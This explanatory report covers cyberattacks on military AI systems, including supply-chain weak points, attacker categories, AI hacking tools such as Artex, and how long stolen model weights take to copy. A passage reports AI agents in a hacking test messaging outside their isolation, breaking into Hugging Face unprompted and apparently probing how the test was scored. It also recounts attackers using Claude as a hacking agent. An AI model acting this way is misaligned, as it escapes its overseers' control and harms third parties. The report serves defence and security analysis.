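# Cyberattacks on military AI systems, in storage and in use

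## What an AI system consists of and how an attack can damage it

A military AI system is a computer system in which at least one part, the model, has learned its task from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. The system also includes cameras, computers, ordinary programs and stored data, and it depends on the firms that supply and maintain them. An attacker who gains access to any of these parts or firms can steal parts of the system, make it work worse or stop it from working.

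Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). Ukraine uses it to analyse battlefield data for command and damage assessment, and to locate Russian forces from intelligence and social media. Some Ukrainian drones carry software that steers them and picks out the target when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Much of Ukraine's AI still has a limited or supporting role. Russian use is harder to verify, though the committee cites evidence of AI target identification in loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until a target appears and then dive on it. The evidence for AI in logistics is weaker. A British Ministry of Defence policy document gives last-mile resupply, the final leg of a delivery to troops, as an example of what AI can do for defence, but this does not show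 that any unit uses such a system.

### From photographs to a flying model

An army that wants a small reconnaissance drone to mark vehicles in its camera picture first needs aerial photographs, and people to draw a box around each object and label it. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind, trained on 1,700 drone images with over 4,100 labels in seven classes, including tank, artillery, soldier and vehicle. The labels are stored in plain text files, one per image, which give the class and coordinates of each box. Anyone who can edit those files can easily relabel a tank as an ordinary vehicle.

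Most developers download a model that somebody else has already trained on everyday pictures, and adapt it. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for military use. The team came from European research institutes and arms companies such as Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The footage included T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, and nobody outside the project had access to it. The best detector approached an average precision of 30 percent, a score that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. Extra training on civilian drone photographs from Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened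 them from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial. The drone therefore depends on both a public model and a secret collection of military images. These have different weak points, because the army never saw how the model was made, and an enemy would want to see the images.

Training itself is arithmetic. A model is a very long formula, and its weights are the constants in that formula. A computer puts an image through the formula, compares the output with the human label and expresses the error as one number, the loss *L*. It then adjusts every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

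*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w*, the gradient, measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes. Shuvo and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 rounds, which took about an hour on a cloud service's graphics processor. They kept the weights that did best on validation images, which they had not used to adjust the weights.

A trained model is stored as a fairly small file. One vehicle detector in *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) has 20.0 million weights, which take up about 80 megabytes at four bytes each. The drone-based vehicle detectors in *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) range from 23.6 to 256 megabytes. The smallest scored 93.7 percent and the largest 97.1, but the smallest processed about ten times as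 many images per second, which explains why engineers put small models on drones. They can shrink a model further by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits, for instance from 32 to 8. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that this conversion gives an attacker another opportunity to alter the model.

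In flight, the drone's edge device (the small computer on board that runs the model) loads the file and runs each camera image through the formula with the weights fixed. This step, called inference, produces boxes and labels. Shuvo and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds for inference, or 9 to 10 including the preparation before it and the clean-up after it. They left optimisation for edge devices to later work, so a drone's own computer may well need longer. The drone in this example does not learn in flight, so any fault in the file remains on every flight until someone replaces the file.

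### The six components

In March 2026 eight national cyber agencies issued joint guidance on the AI supply chain, which is all the suppliers, components and services used to build a system and keep it running. The signatories come from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*). The guidance revises an Australian text. The additions in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) include advice on quarantining data before use and on testing whether a model behaves as expected.

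NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* lists six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The guidance is for organisations of all kinds and does not discuss weapons, but the list also fits the drone.

| Component | In the drone example | How damage can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The army's labelled aerial images, and the public pictures behind the downloaded model | Someone plants false examples, or copies the secret images |
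| Models | The downloaded detector and the finished weights file | Someone changes the weights or hides malicious code in the file |
| Software | The training framework, image libraries and the program that runs the model on board | A developer installs a counterfeit library, or leaves a known flaw open |
| Infrastructure | The servers and networks that hold the images, train the model and send out updates | An intruder gets into a server |
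| Hardware | Graphics processors at the training site; the edge device and flight controller on the drone | A supplier delivers a device with flawed or altered firmware, the low-level software that starts it |
| Third-party services | A cloud host, a labelling contractor, a maintenance firm | An intruder breaks into the contractor and goes on from there |

The agencies cover infrastructure and hardware in a single chapter because most of the risks to them resemble those of conventional computer systems. AI's data and models introduce new risks. An inspector can read a program line by line but cannot check 20 million weights that way, and NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing.

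### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from an attack by what the owner loses. According to a primer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attackers violate a machine learning system's confidentiality when they make it leak information, its integrity when they cause it to make mistakes, and its availability when they stop it from working.

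The drone loses confidentiality if, for instance, an intruder copies the weights file from the training server. The drone flies as well as before, and its owner may never find out, but the enemy can now test camouflage against the copy. The drone loses integrity if the intruder changes the label files before training, so that the finished drone reports a tank as an ordinary vehicle. It loses availability if somebody erases the weights file from the edge device, because the detector then cannot start and the crew has only raw video.

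Different parts of an AI system need different protection. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, calls for integrity in the model, data and software, confidentiality in the model and training data, and availability and integrity in the output. It defines "AI corruption" broadly, as any manipulation of data, hardware or software, deliberate or not, that produces missing, inaccurate or misleading results, denies or degrades the use of the system, or exposes hidden information.

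Operators can notice a disabled system more easily than a degraded one. A disabled detector draws no boxes, so the operator notices within seconds, goes back to watching the video and reports a fault. A degraded detector still draws boxes at the usual speed and in the usual colours, but misses one tank in three. According to Smith and Ingram, an attacker can degrade a system by slowing it down, lowering its accuracy or flooding its output with false alarms until the operators stop trusting it.

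A model may not reveal that it has been attacked. The National Academies committee explains that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside what they learned from. Accuracy also drifts down for innocent reasons, such as dirt on a sensor, a changed landscape or an update to the camera software. An operator who sees poor results in snow has little reason to suspect sabotage, particularly when even the best public detector in the trial by Liezenga and colleagues stayed below 30 percent. A sensible check is to run the model at intervals on reference images with known answers, but NCSC-NZ and its partners caution that this comparison is worthless if an attacker has reached those images too. The check also misses a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the picture, unless a test image happens to contain the trigger.

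### Two meanings of "in storage"

Files at rest are the images, labels, weights and program code stored on servers, backup disks and developers' laptops while not in use. They are easy to copy, and many weapons may use the same file. If an attacker changes the master copy of the weights before the army loads them onto 500 drones, all 500 receive the altered weights.

"In storage" can also mean finished weapons waiting in a depot, each with its own copy of the weights on its own edge device. A drone stored in a crate with its battery removed has no network connection to break into, but an attacker could tamper with it before it arrives, gain physical access to it in the depot, or compromise it when a technician connects it to install an update. Smith and Ingram list model drift, insufficient monitoring, unpatched systems and insecure update mechanisms as the weaknesses of an AI system after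 deployment. They wrote about systems in operation, but at least two of these weaknesses also apply to stored weapons. A drone that has spent two years in a crate has missed two years of software patches, and its model was trained on images of vehicles and camouflage that the enemy may since have changed.

### Ordinary intrusion and attacks on learning

Ordinary intrusion means breaking into the computers around a model by methods that work against any computer, such as using a stolen password, an unpatched flaw, a counterfeit software package or a dishonest employee. The intruder can then copy, change or delete weights and images like any other files.

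Other attacks exploit the way models learn. Data poisoning plants false or crafted examples in the training data. An adversarial example is an input that a working model misreads, such as an image of a vehicle with a specially designed pattern on its roof. Training uses the gradient to change the model's weights so that its error falls. Many published attacks leave the weights alone and use the gradient to calculate which changes to an image would make the error rise. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven major types of attack on AI systems.

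Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary intrusion is often the more practical choice for an attacker who has access to the system. Calculating an exact gradient requires the weights, which an outsider does not normally have. Altering the picture between the camera and the model requires a position inside the victim's network. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an attacker with that position can do worse. Such an attacker could delete the file instead of computing a subtle pattern of pixels. An attacker without this access has to change the physical object. Zhang and colleagues judged that hiding objects from military AI in this way is harder than the academic literature implies, and that cheaper and more effective methods often exist. The National Academies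 committee similarly concluded that the most likely risks come through cyber access and that traditional threats "frequently dominate" the new ones.

These are specialists' judgements, not a count of attacks on military systems. The nearest thing to a field observation concerns software that watches networks for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Smith and Ingram also rely on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support. A network monitor is also a poor comparison for a drone, because an enemy can paint, cover and move the things a drone photographs.

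Most of the disagreement is over the phrase "assuming access". CSET stresses that attackers can exploit some weaknesses of machine learning with little or no access to the victim's system, and that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses as they would ordinary software. RAND's experiments partly support this. In a digital test on a small public image set, attacks prepared without any knowledge of the target model cut its accuracy from 73 to 18 percent. The test did not cover the hard part of such an attack, getting the altered image in front of the model.

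The main danger should therefore depend on where the system is. For weights on a server, or a command post full of networked computers, it is ordinary intrusion. For a drone flying without a data link, the enemy's best way to attack may be through the camera. Attackers can also combine these methods. An intruder with a stolen password can plant poisoned images, and closing the account afterwards does not repair the models already trained on them.

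## Who attacks AI systems, from intelligence services to criminal groups

Attackers who could damage a military AI system range from one person working alone for a few days to intelligence services with thousands of staff. Their resources limit which parts of the system they can reach. Almost anyone can find a password that a developer has left in public code, but tampering with a drone in a guarded depot requires people at the site.

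### RAND's five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them, regardless of what the attacker does after gaining access. The report covers the theft of weights from AI companies but not data poisoning. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study on the theft of research know-how, uses the same definitions.

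| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
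| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, some of them trained in recruiting sources or in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
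| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states value most |

The budget works out to $100,000 per person for both a crime syndicate and a standard state operation. The state's advantages at that level are that it has ten times as many people, can intercept communications, and can give its hackers legal cover. The budget per person rises only in the top category, to $1 million.

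RAND's categories rate individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A service that can mount a billion-dollar operation will still use cheap methods against a target with weak passwords. The categories are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND pairs each with a security level meant to withstand it. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about the strongest two categories. RAND also collected figures that give some idea of the scale of state effort. A former FBI director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

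### What AI hacking tools have changed for weak attackers

In June 2024, shortly after RAND published its scale, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said that AI could take a beginner to an intermediate level (FedScoop, *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'*, 2024). By November 2026, the FBI was warning that people with minimal expertise could carry out sophisticated attacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026).

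The warning concerned Artex, a free program that a developer known as Autumn-27 published in July 2026 for authorised security tests. Artex has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, and sets a goal. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out steps with little supervision, then perform most of the test or attack. The developer withdrew the code in October after criminals and spies began using it, but copies still circulate. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August and lists defence among the targeted sectors. In some cases, attackers gained privileged access, the kind an administrator has, less than three hours after choosing a target.

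AI tools mainly increase the speed and number of attacks. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that a human hacker can type up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500, as The Vanguard USA relayed in *CrowdStrike* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly said in a 30 November alert that such tools leave attackers' techniques unchanged but let them attack more organisations in more ways, as MeriTalk reports in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

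Number matters because of simple probability. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND noted that the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. An attacker who tries five organisations then has about a 10 percent chance of getting into at least one, and an attacker who tries 200 has about a 98 percent chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, because firms that have all repaired the same flaw will all resist an attack that relies on it. Trying many organisations also helps a thief who will blackmail any defence supplier more than a spy who needs the training images of one particular drone.

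Cost is also unlikely to stop a weak attacker. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, this would cost $700, which is within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur.

The best example of a weak attacker doing serious harm is the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, using the AI hacking framework Artex. CrowdStrike thought one individual based in China was probably responsible, not a confirmed state group, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A person working alone belongs in RAND's two lowest categories of attacker, though nobody has said how skilled this one was.

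AI tools do not give an amateur the capabilities of an intelligence service. By default, Artex does not conceal its activity, and its bursts of rapid requests stand out in a network's records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says such tools "trade stealth for speed", as Help Net Security reported in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), but warns that later ones may be quieter. RAND found eight methods of attack that are probably feasible only for its two categories of state attacker. If CISA is right that AI tools repeat known techniques, they do not give an amateur those methods. They also do not recruit insiders, such as a depot technician.

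The experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes. The FBI says that Artex is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals. A defence ministry may guard its own network well but still rely on dozens of firms that run such portals.

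### State services

States attack the defence industry to learn what a rival can do, copy its technology, and prepare or carry out disruption. Microsoft's 2025 report lists China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as active in espionage, influence operations and disruption, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025). They often get in by ordinary methods, and most breaches in Microsoft's data begin with a stolen or guessed password.

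China has the clearest interest in AI itself. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 percent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms to China-linked groups, and says these groups want AI capabilities that China cannot build fast enough. One group's password-guessing campaign affected more than 340 organisations in the United States. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures depend on what its own analysts can see.

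CrowdStrike's most detailed account of attacks on defence companies concerns a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that, over 11 days from 17 October 2026, the group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including US defence and semiconductor companies and several foreign ministries. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that number includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. None of these reports says that the group took a military model or its training data.

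North Korea wants money as well as secrets. Its operatives take jobs at technology firms under false identities and send their pay to the regime's weapons programmes, which makes them insiders as well as state agents. Iran is suspected of sabotage. France blamed a cyber unit linked to the Iranian government for an attack on hundreds of internet-connected supermarket refrigerators in October 2026, and Tehran firmly denied it, according to the AFP report in Antena 3's *Canada a fost ținta unui atac cibernetic realizat cu ajutorul AI*. Whoever did it wanted to disable equipment rather than copy files, and an army would fear the same harm to its drones. Suspicion is hard to tell from proof in Russia's case, as the Canadian breach described below illustrates.

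States also attack the companies that build general-purpose AI. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unspecified security reviews, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The assessments are outside estimates of the companies' defences and are not evidence that anyone has stolen the models.

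### Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude as their hacking agent that September. Human operators reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the theft of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI, but adds that some researchers doubt it was as successful or autonomous as reported.

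Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic holds the records of what Claude did. The company has an interest in showing that it catches such misuse, and perhaps also in showing how capable its model is, but it was also reporting a failure of its own safeguards. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score, 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as actors it rates as medium risk. In Anthropic's view, the campaign stood out for the way an agent combined the techniques.

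Evidence from 2026 supports part of Anthropic's original account. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign that show AI agents planning and carrying out much of the work, with an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. This is close to the division of labour Anthropic described, although CrowdStrike was watching a different group. A researcher at Google's threat intelligence group said, however, that there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. It seems safe to conclude that AI can do most of the labour in an intrusion while people choose the target. It is still uncertain how well GTG-1002 succeeded.

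### The breach of a US intelligence analysis system

On 24 November 2026 news broke that intruders had reached a computer system used by the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The system searches public and commercially available material, such as social media posts and satellite pictures, for intelligence. Classified material was not at risk, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in the Tehran Times article *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*. An ODNI official said that critical capabilities had continued without disruption.

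TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the intruders took data, while the *Times*'s sources said it was unclear what information had been compromised. Even public material in such a system can be revealing, because analysts' searches show which governments and weapons they are watching and which they are not. Security specialists quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) made this point about gaps in American intelligence collection. None of these accounts states whether the system ran AI models of its own. Any software that helps analysts or commanders carries a similar risk, because its users' questions can be as useful to an intruder as the data.

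People familiar with the investigation believed the hackers had used Artex. Two of them saw this as one sign that China might be responsible, though investigators did not yet know who was behind the intrusion. By 4 December US officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out this intrusion and others at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to the *Times* report summarised in IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. None of the agencies had publicly confirmed this by that evening, and China's embassy rejected the accusation.

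The use of Artex is weak evidence of the attacker's identity because anyone could download the program. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet. Microsoft had seen six groups using it, some from China, some from North Korea and one that worked for profit. Gulf News points out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's alert on Artex did not mention the breaches at US agencies. Microsoft's findings about a China-aligned group do not show that the same group broke into the intelligence system.

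AI tools also obscure an attacker's skill, which investigators might otherwise use as a clue. Google's researcher described the Vapor Panda campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers. Meyers of CrowdStrike called the same group sophisticated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. If specialists disagree this much about a campaign whose transcripts CrowdStrike recovered, readers can learn very little about the hackers from a bare report that they "used Artex".

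Better evidence would come from the machines that control the attack, the accounts used to pay for the language model and the instructions the operator types. CrowdStrike traced the Vapor Panda campaign to a single Artex controller. US investigators may have similar records for the intelligence system, which would explain their growing confidence. They have not published any so far, so outsiders cannot test the reported official judgement of a Chinese link.

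### The breach of Canada's arms-export system

On 25 November 2026, Canadian officials discovered a breach in New Export Controls Online, the government website where companies apply for permits to export military and strategic goods. They took the site offline, restored it on 28 November and announced the breach two days later. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, then said the breach had affected about 125,000 documents and roughly 4,600 people and organisations, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). Nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permit applications in 2025 concerned munitions, according to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*.

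A permit application names the product, the buyer, the end user and the destination. The head of a Canadian AI company with military contracts described this information as "essentially your entire product line and customer list all in one place" in *Canada contained AI-enabled cyberattack on NEXCOL export portal, 4,600 affected*, HeadTopics' repost of a CTV report. He expected the attackers to send the firms convincing fraudulent emails that quoted real application numbers and customers. The head of a robotics company said the combined files could reveal capabilities that Canadian firms had not made public. Such a list would be very useful to an enemy looking for the supplier of a drone's camera or target-recognition software, because many of Canada's most advanced military systems come from small and medium-sized firms.

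The government's chief information officer linked several weeks of unauthorised activity on federal networks to "malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". Officials did not give their evidence for AI use, and they have not named the attackers or identified Artex as the tool. Christian Leuprecht of the Royal Military College of Canada strongly suspected a state and saw a resemblance to Russian campaigns in Europe, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Defense Export System Targeted by AI Cyberattack*. The robotics executive blamed Russia, citing Canada's support for Ukraine.

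Both men are arguing from motive. Russia would want to know which Canadian firms supply Ukraine, but China would want the technology, and a criminal could sell the files to either. Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, declined to say which country might be responsible, which is reasonable given that no technical evidence has been published. Leuprecht also suggested that an intruder might alter the records. Officials would then have to review them at length, which could delay equipment deliveries to allies even if nobody stole any files.

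### Criminal groups

Criminals attack for money, either by encrypting a victim's files and demanding payment for the key (ransomware) or by threatening to publish stolen data. In Microsoft's 2025 report, more than half of the attacks with a known motive were financial, and only a small share were espionage. That share may understate espionage, because spies try to conceal their attacks while extortionists announce theirs.

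Most criminals prefer to log in with a stolen password. Malicious programs collect passwords from infected computers, and dealers called access brokers sell them to extortion groups. CrowdStrike found brokers advertising access to 277 technology organisations, nearly 30 percent more than before. Extortion groups named 572 technology organisations on the websites where they publish victims' data. Ransomware at a firm that trains a drone's detector would encrypt the labelled images and weights along with ordinary files such as payroll records, and the criminals may not know what they have encrypted.

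According to Control Risks' *The agentic shift*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that a single criminal actor had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to find victims, steal passwords and break into at least 17 organisations for extortion. On RAND's scale, an established crime syndicate has ten professionals and a budget of $1 million. The break-ins suggest that AI can replace some of those ten people, although the number of victims is little evidence of how well they had protected themselves.

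Criminals also steal AI services directly. In October and November 2026, Amazon observed a campaign in which Artex agents searched for the access keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more, as The Vanguard USA describes in *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). A defence contractor that leaves such a key in public code could end up paying for attacks on other firms. Amazon had moderate confidence that several China-linked groups were behind the Artex activity it recorded, so the theft may not be purely criminal.

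### Hacktivists and insiders

Hacktivists attack for a political cause and usually want publicity. They typically flood a website with traffic until it fails, or publish stolen documents to embarrass the owner. Nobody had claimed responsibility for the breach of the US intelligence system when TechRadar reported on it, which is slight evidence that hacktivists were not behind it. A claim would not have settled who did it, because a state can pose as a hacktivist group.

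RAND has no category for hacktivists, but many would fall into its amateur category. Amateurs' attempts were until recently limited by the hours volunteers could spare, but AI tools relax that limit. Hacktivists may matter less for battlefield AI, because a group that wants attention can get it more easily by attacking a ministry's website than a drone's weights file.

Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders must obtain. They may act out of anger or conviction, for money or under blackmail, and some leak secrets by accident. RAND puts them in the same category as crime syndicates because robust protection against the two costs about the same, although an insider has far less money and skill. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about many attacks but broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. Participants in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave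 the highest priority to human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and placing an agent in a job.

North Korea routinely places people in jobs at the firms it targets. CrowdStrike describes a group it calls Famous Chollima, which used AI to improve its false identities and set up front companies in the United States to win remote jobs at technology firms. CrowdStrike attributes 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions against the sector, in which a person operates inside the network, to this group. This figure and the 58 percent for China must come from different counts, because they add up to more than 100 percent. The method is still a serious concern for military AI, because a remote worker who labels aerial photographs needs access to them and could copy secret images or mislabel tanks without breaking into any system.

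### AI agents acting outside their instructions

RAND assumes in its scale that somebody decides to attack. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the main public sites where developers download models, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities.

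METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the testers had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

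This combination does not fit any of the usual attackers. The agents had no political or financial aim, and OpenAI, which operated them, later moved to contain them. They resembled insiders in that they started with computing power and tools OpenAI had given them, but a human insider could not call on 700 others working at machine speed.

For armed forces, the victim matters as much as the attacker. The reconnaissance drone described earlier began with a model that somebody else had trained, and an army's contractor would look for such a model in a public store. An intruder who can change files there may affect buyers who have no dispute with anyone involved. The incident also complicates attribution, because investigators who trace an attack to a company's servers, or even to a military laboratory, can no longer assume that its staff ordered it.

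### Where states and criminals overlap

Governments and security companies still label attackers as state or criminal. These labels reflect real differences in aim but are less useful for predicting tools and methods. According to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), Microsoft saw six groups using Artex, including Salt Typhoon, known for spying on US telecommunications companies, and Storm-3358, which works for profit from Cambodia. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, now claims to own Artex and sells a commercial version, though Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

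Earlier, in July 2025, Microsoft attributed attacks through a flaw in its SharePoint software to two Chinese government-backed groups and to Storm-2603, a suspected criminal organisation in China that used the flaw to spread ransomware, according to a repost on SoylentNews. SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* reports that the victims of the wider campaign included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Because both kinds of group used the same flaw, a victim cannot tell from the point of entry whether the attacker is government-backed or criminal.

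Groups also pass access to victims to one another. The security company Trend Micro found that Salt Typhoon broke into organisations and then handed the access to another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, which shows specialisation among groups aligned with the same state. Access brokers do similar work for money, and the research firm Intel 471 counted 368 active ones in a year, with victims in more than 130 countries. The customers Microsoft describes are ransomware and extortion groups, but an intelligence service could also buy from these brokers through an intermediary, which would save it time and leave a criminal's traces behind. Such sales are plausible but hard to document, as are contracts under which a state hires a criminal group for a single job.

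North Korea's fake employees are both criminal and state attackers, because they commit fraud for profit and the state takes the proceeds. A company that finds one on its staff may be dealing with a fraudster who only wants a salary, a spy who wants its designs, or a fraudster whose superiors will ask for the designs later.

An armed force that finds an intruder has to check for theft and tampering even when the only visible attacker is asking for money, because access passes so easily from one group to another. If criminals have encrypted a training server and done nothing else, the armed force can restore its backups and return to work. But a spy may have copied the model's weights months earlier, or changed them in preparation for war.

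## Theft, alteration and destruction of stored models

An intruder who reaches a model's weights file can copy, change, encrypt or erase it. If the file is erased, an owner with good backups may lose only a day's work. Alteration can do more harm because the owner goes on using the file.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a headquarters uses a large language model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. The file takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 16,000 seconds to copy it, or about 4.4 hours. In general, the copying time in seconds is:

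*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *b* the number of bytes per weight and *r* the speed of the connection in bits per second. The owner can lengthen *t* by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. The table compares the language model with the 80-megabyte vehicle detector described earlier.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Language model, 2 terabytes | Drone detector, 80 megabytes |
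| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Under a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | About a minute |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11 minutes |

Such a limit is practical because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A thousand words of plain text take up about 6 kilobytes, so a link of one megabit per second can carry about 20 such answers every second. A thief would have to fill the whole link for half a year to copy the weights. A headquarters with a few hundred analysts could work within that limit, but a commercial service with millions of customers could not. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Its usefulness probably depends largely on how much data the model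 has to send out.

Thieves can cut the copying time from 185 days to about 46 by first rounding each weight to four bits, which loses some accuracy. They can also avoid the network altogether by carrying the weights out on a disk. Even 185 days is well within the year that RAND allows for a standard state operation. The limit mainly gives the owner time to notice the theft, so somebody has to be watching the traffic.

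Limits on outgoing data don't protect the drone detector, because its 80-megabyte file is smaller than many video clips and a limit strict enough to stop it would also block ordinary email. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report based partly on interviews with experts, calls the weights of the largest models "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes and few people could remove them unseen. Nobody could memorise the detector's file either, but many more people could remove it unseen.

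### What a thief gains

Stealing one of the largest models mainly saves the thief the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A drone's detection model can take as little as an hour to train on a rented processor, so its value to an enemy lies instead in the secret images used to train it and in what the file reveals about the drone's blind spots.

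An enemy with a copy of a model's weights can practice deceiving the model in private. It can use the gradient to calculate exactly how each change to an image affects the model's output. An attacker without the weights has to estimate this from the outputs of many queries, as Smith and Ingram explain, and the owner may notice the queries.

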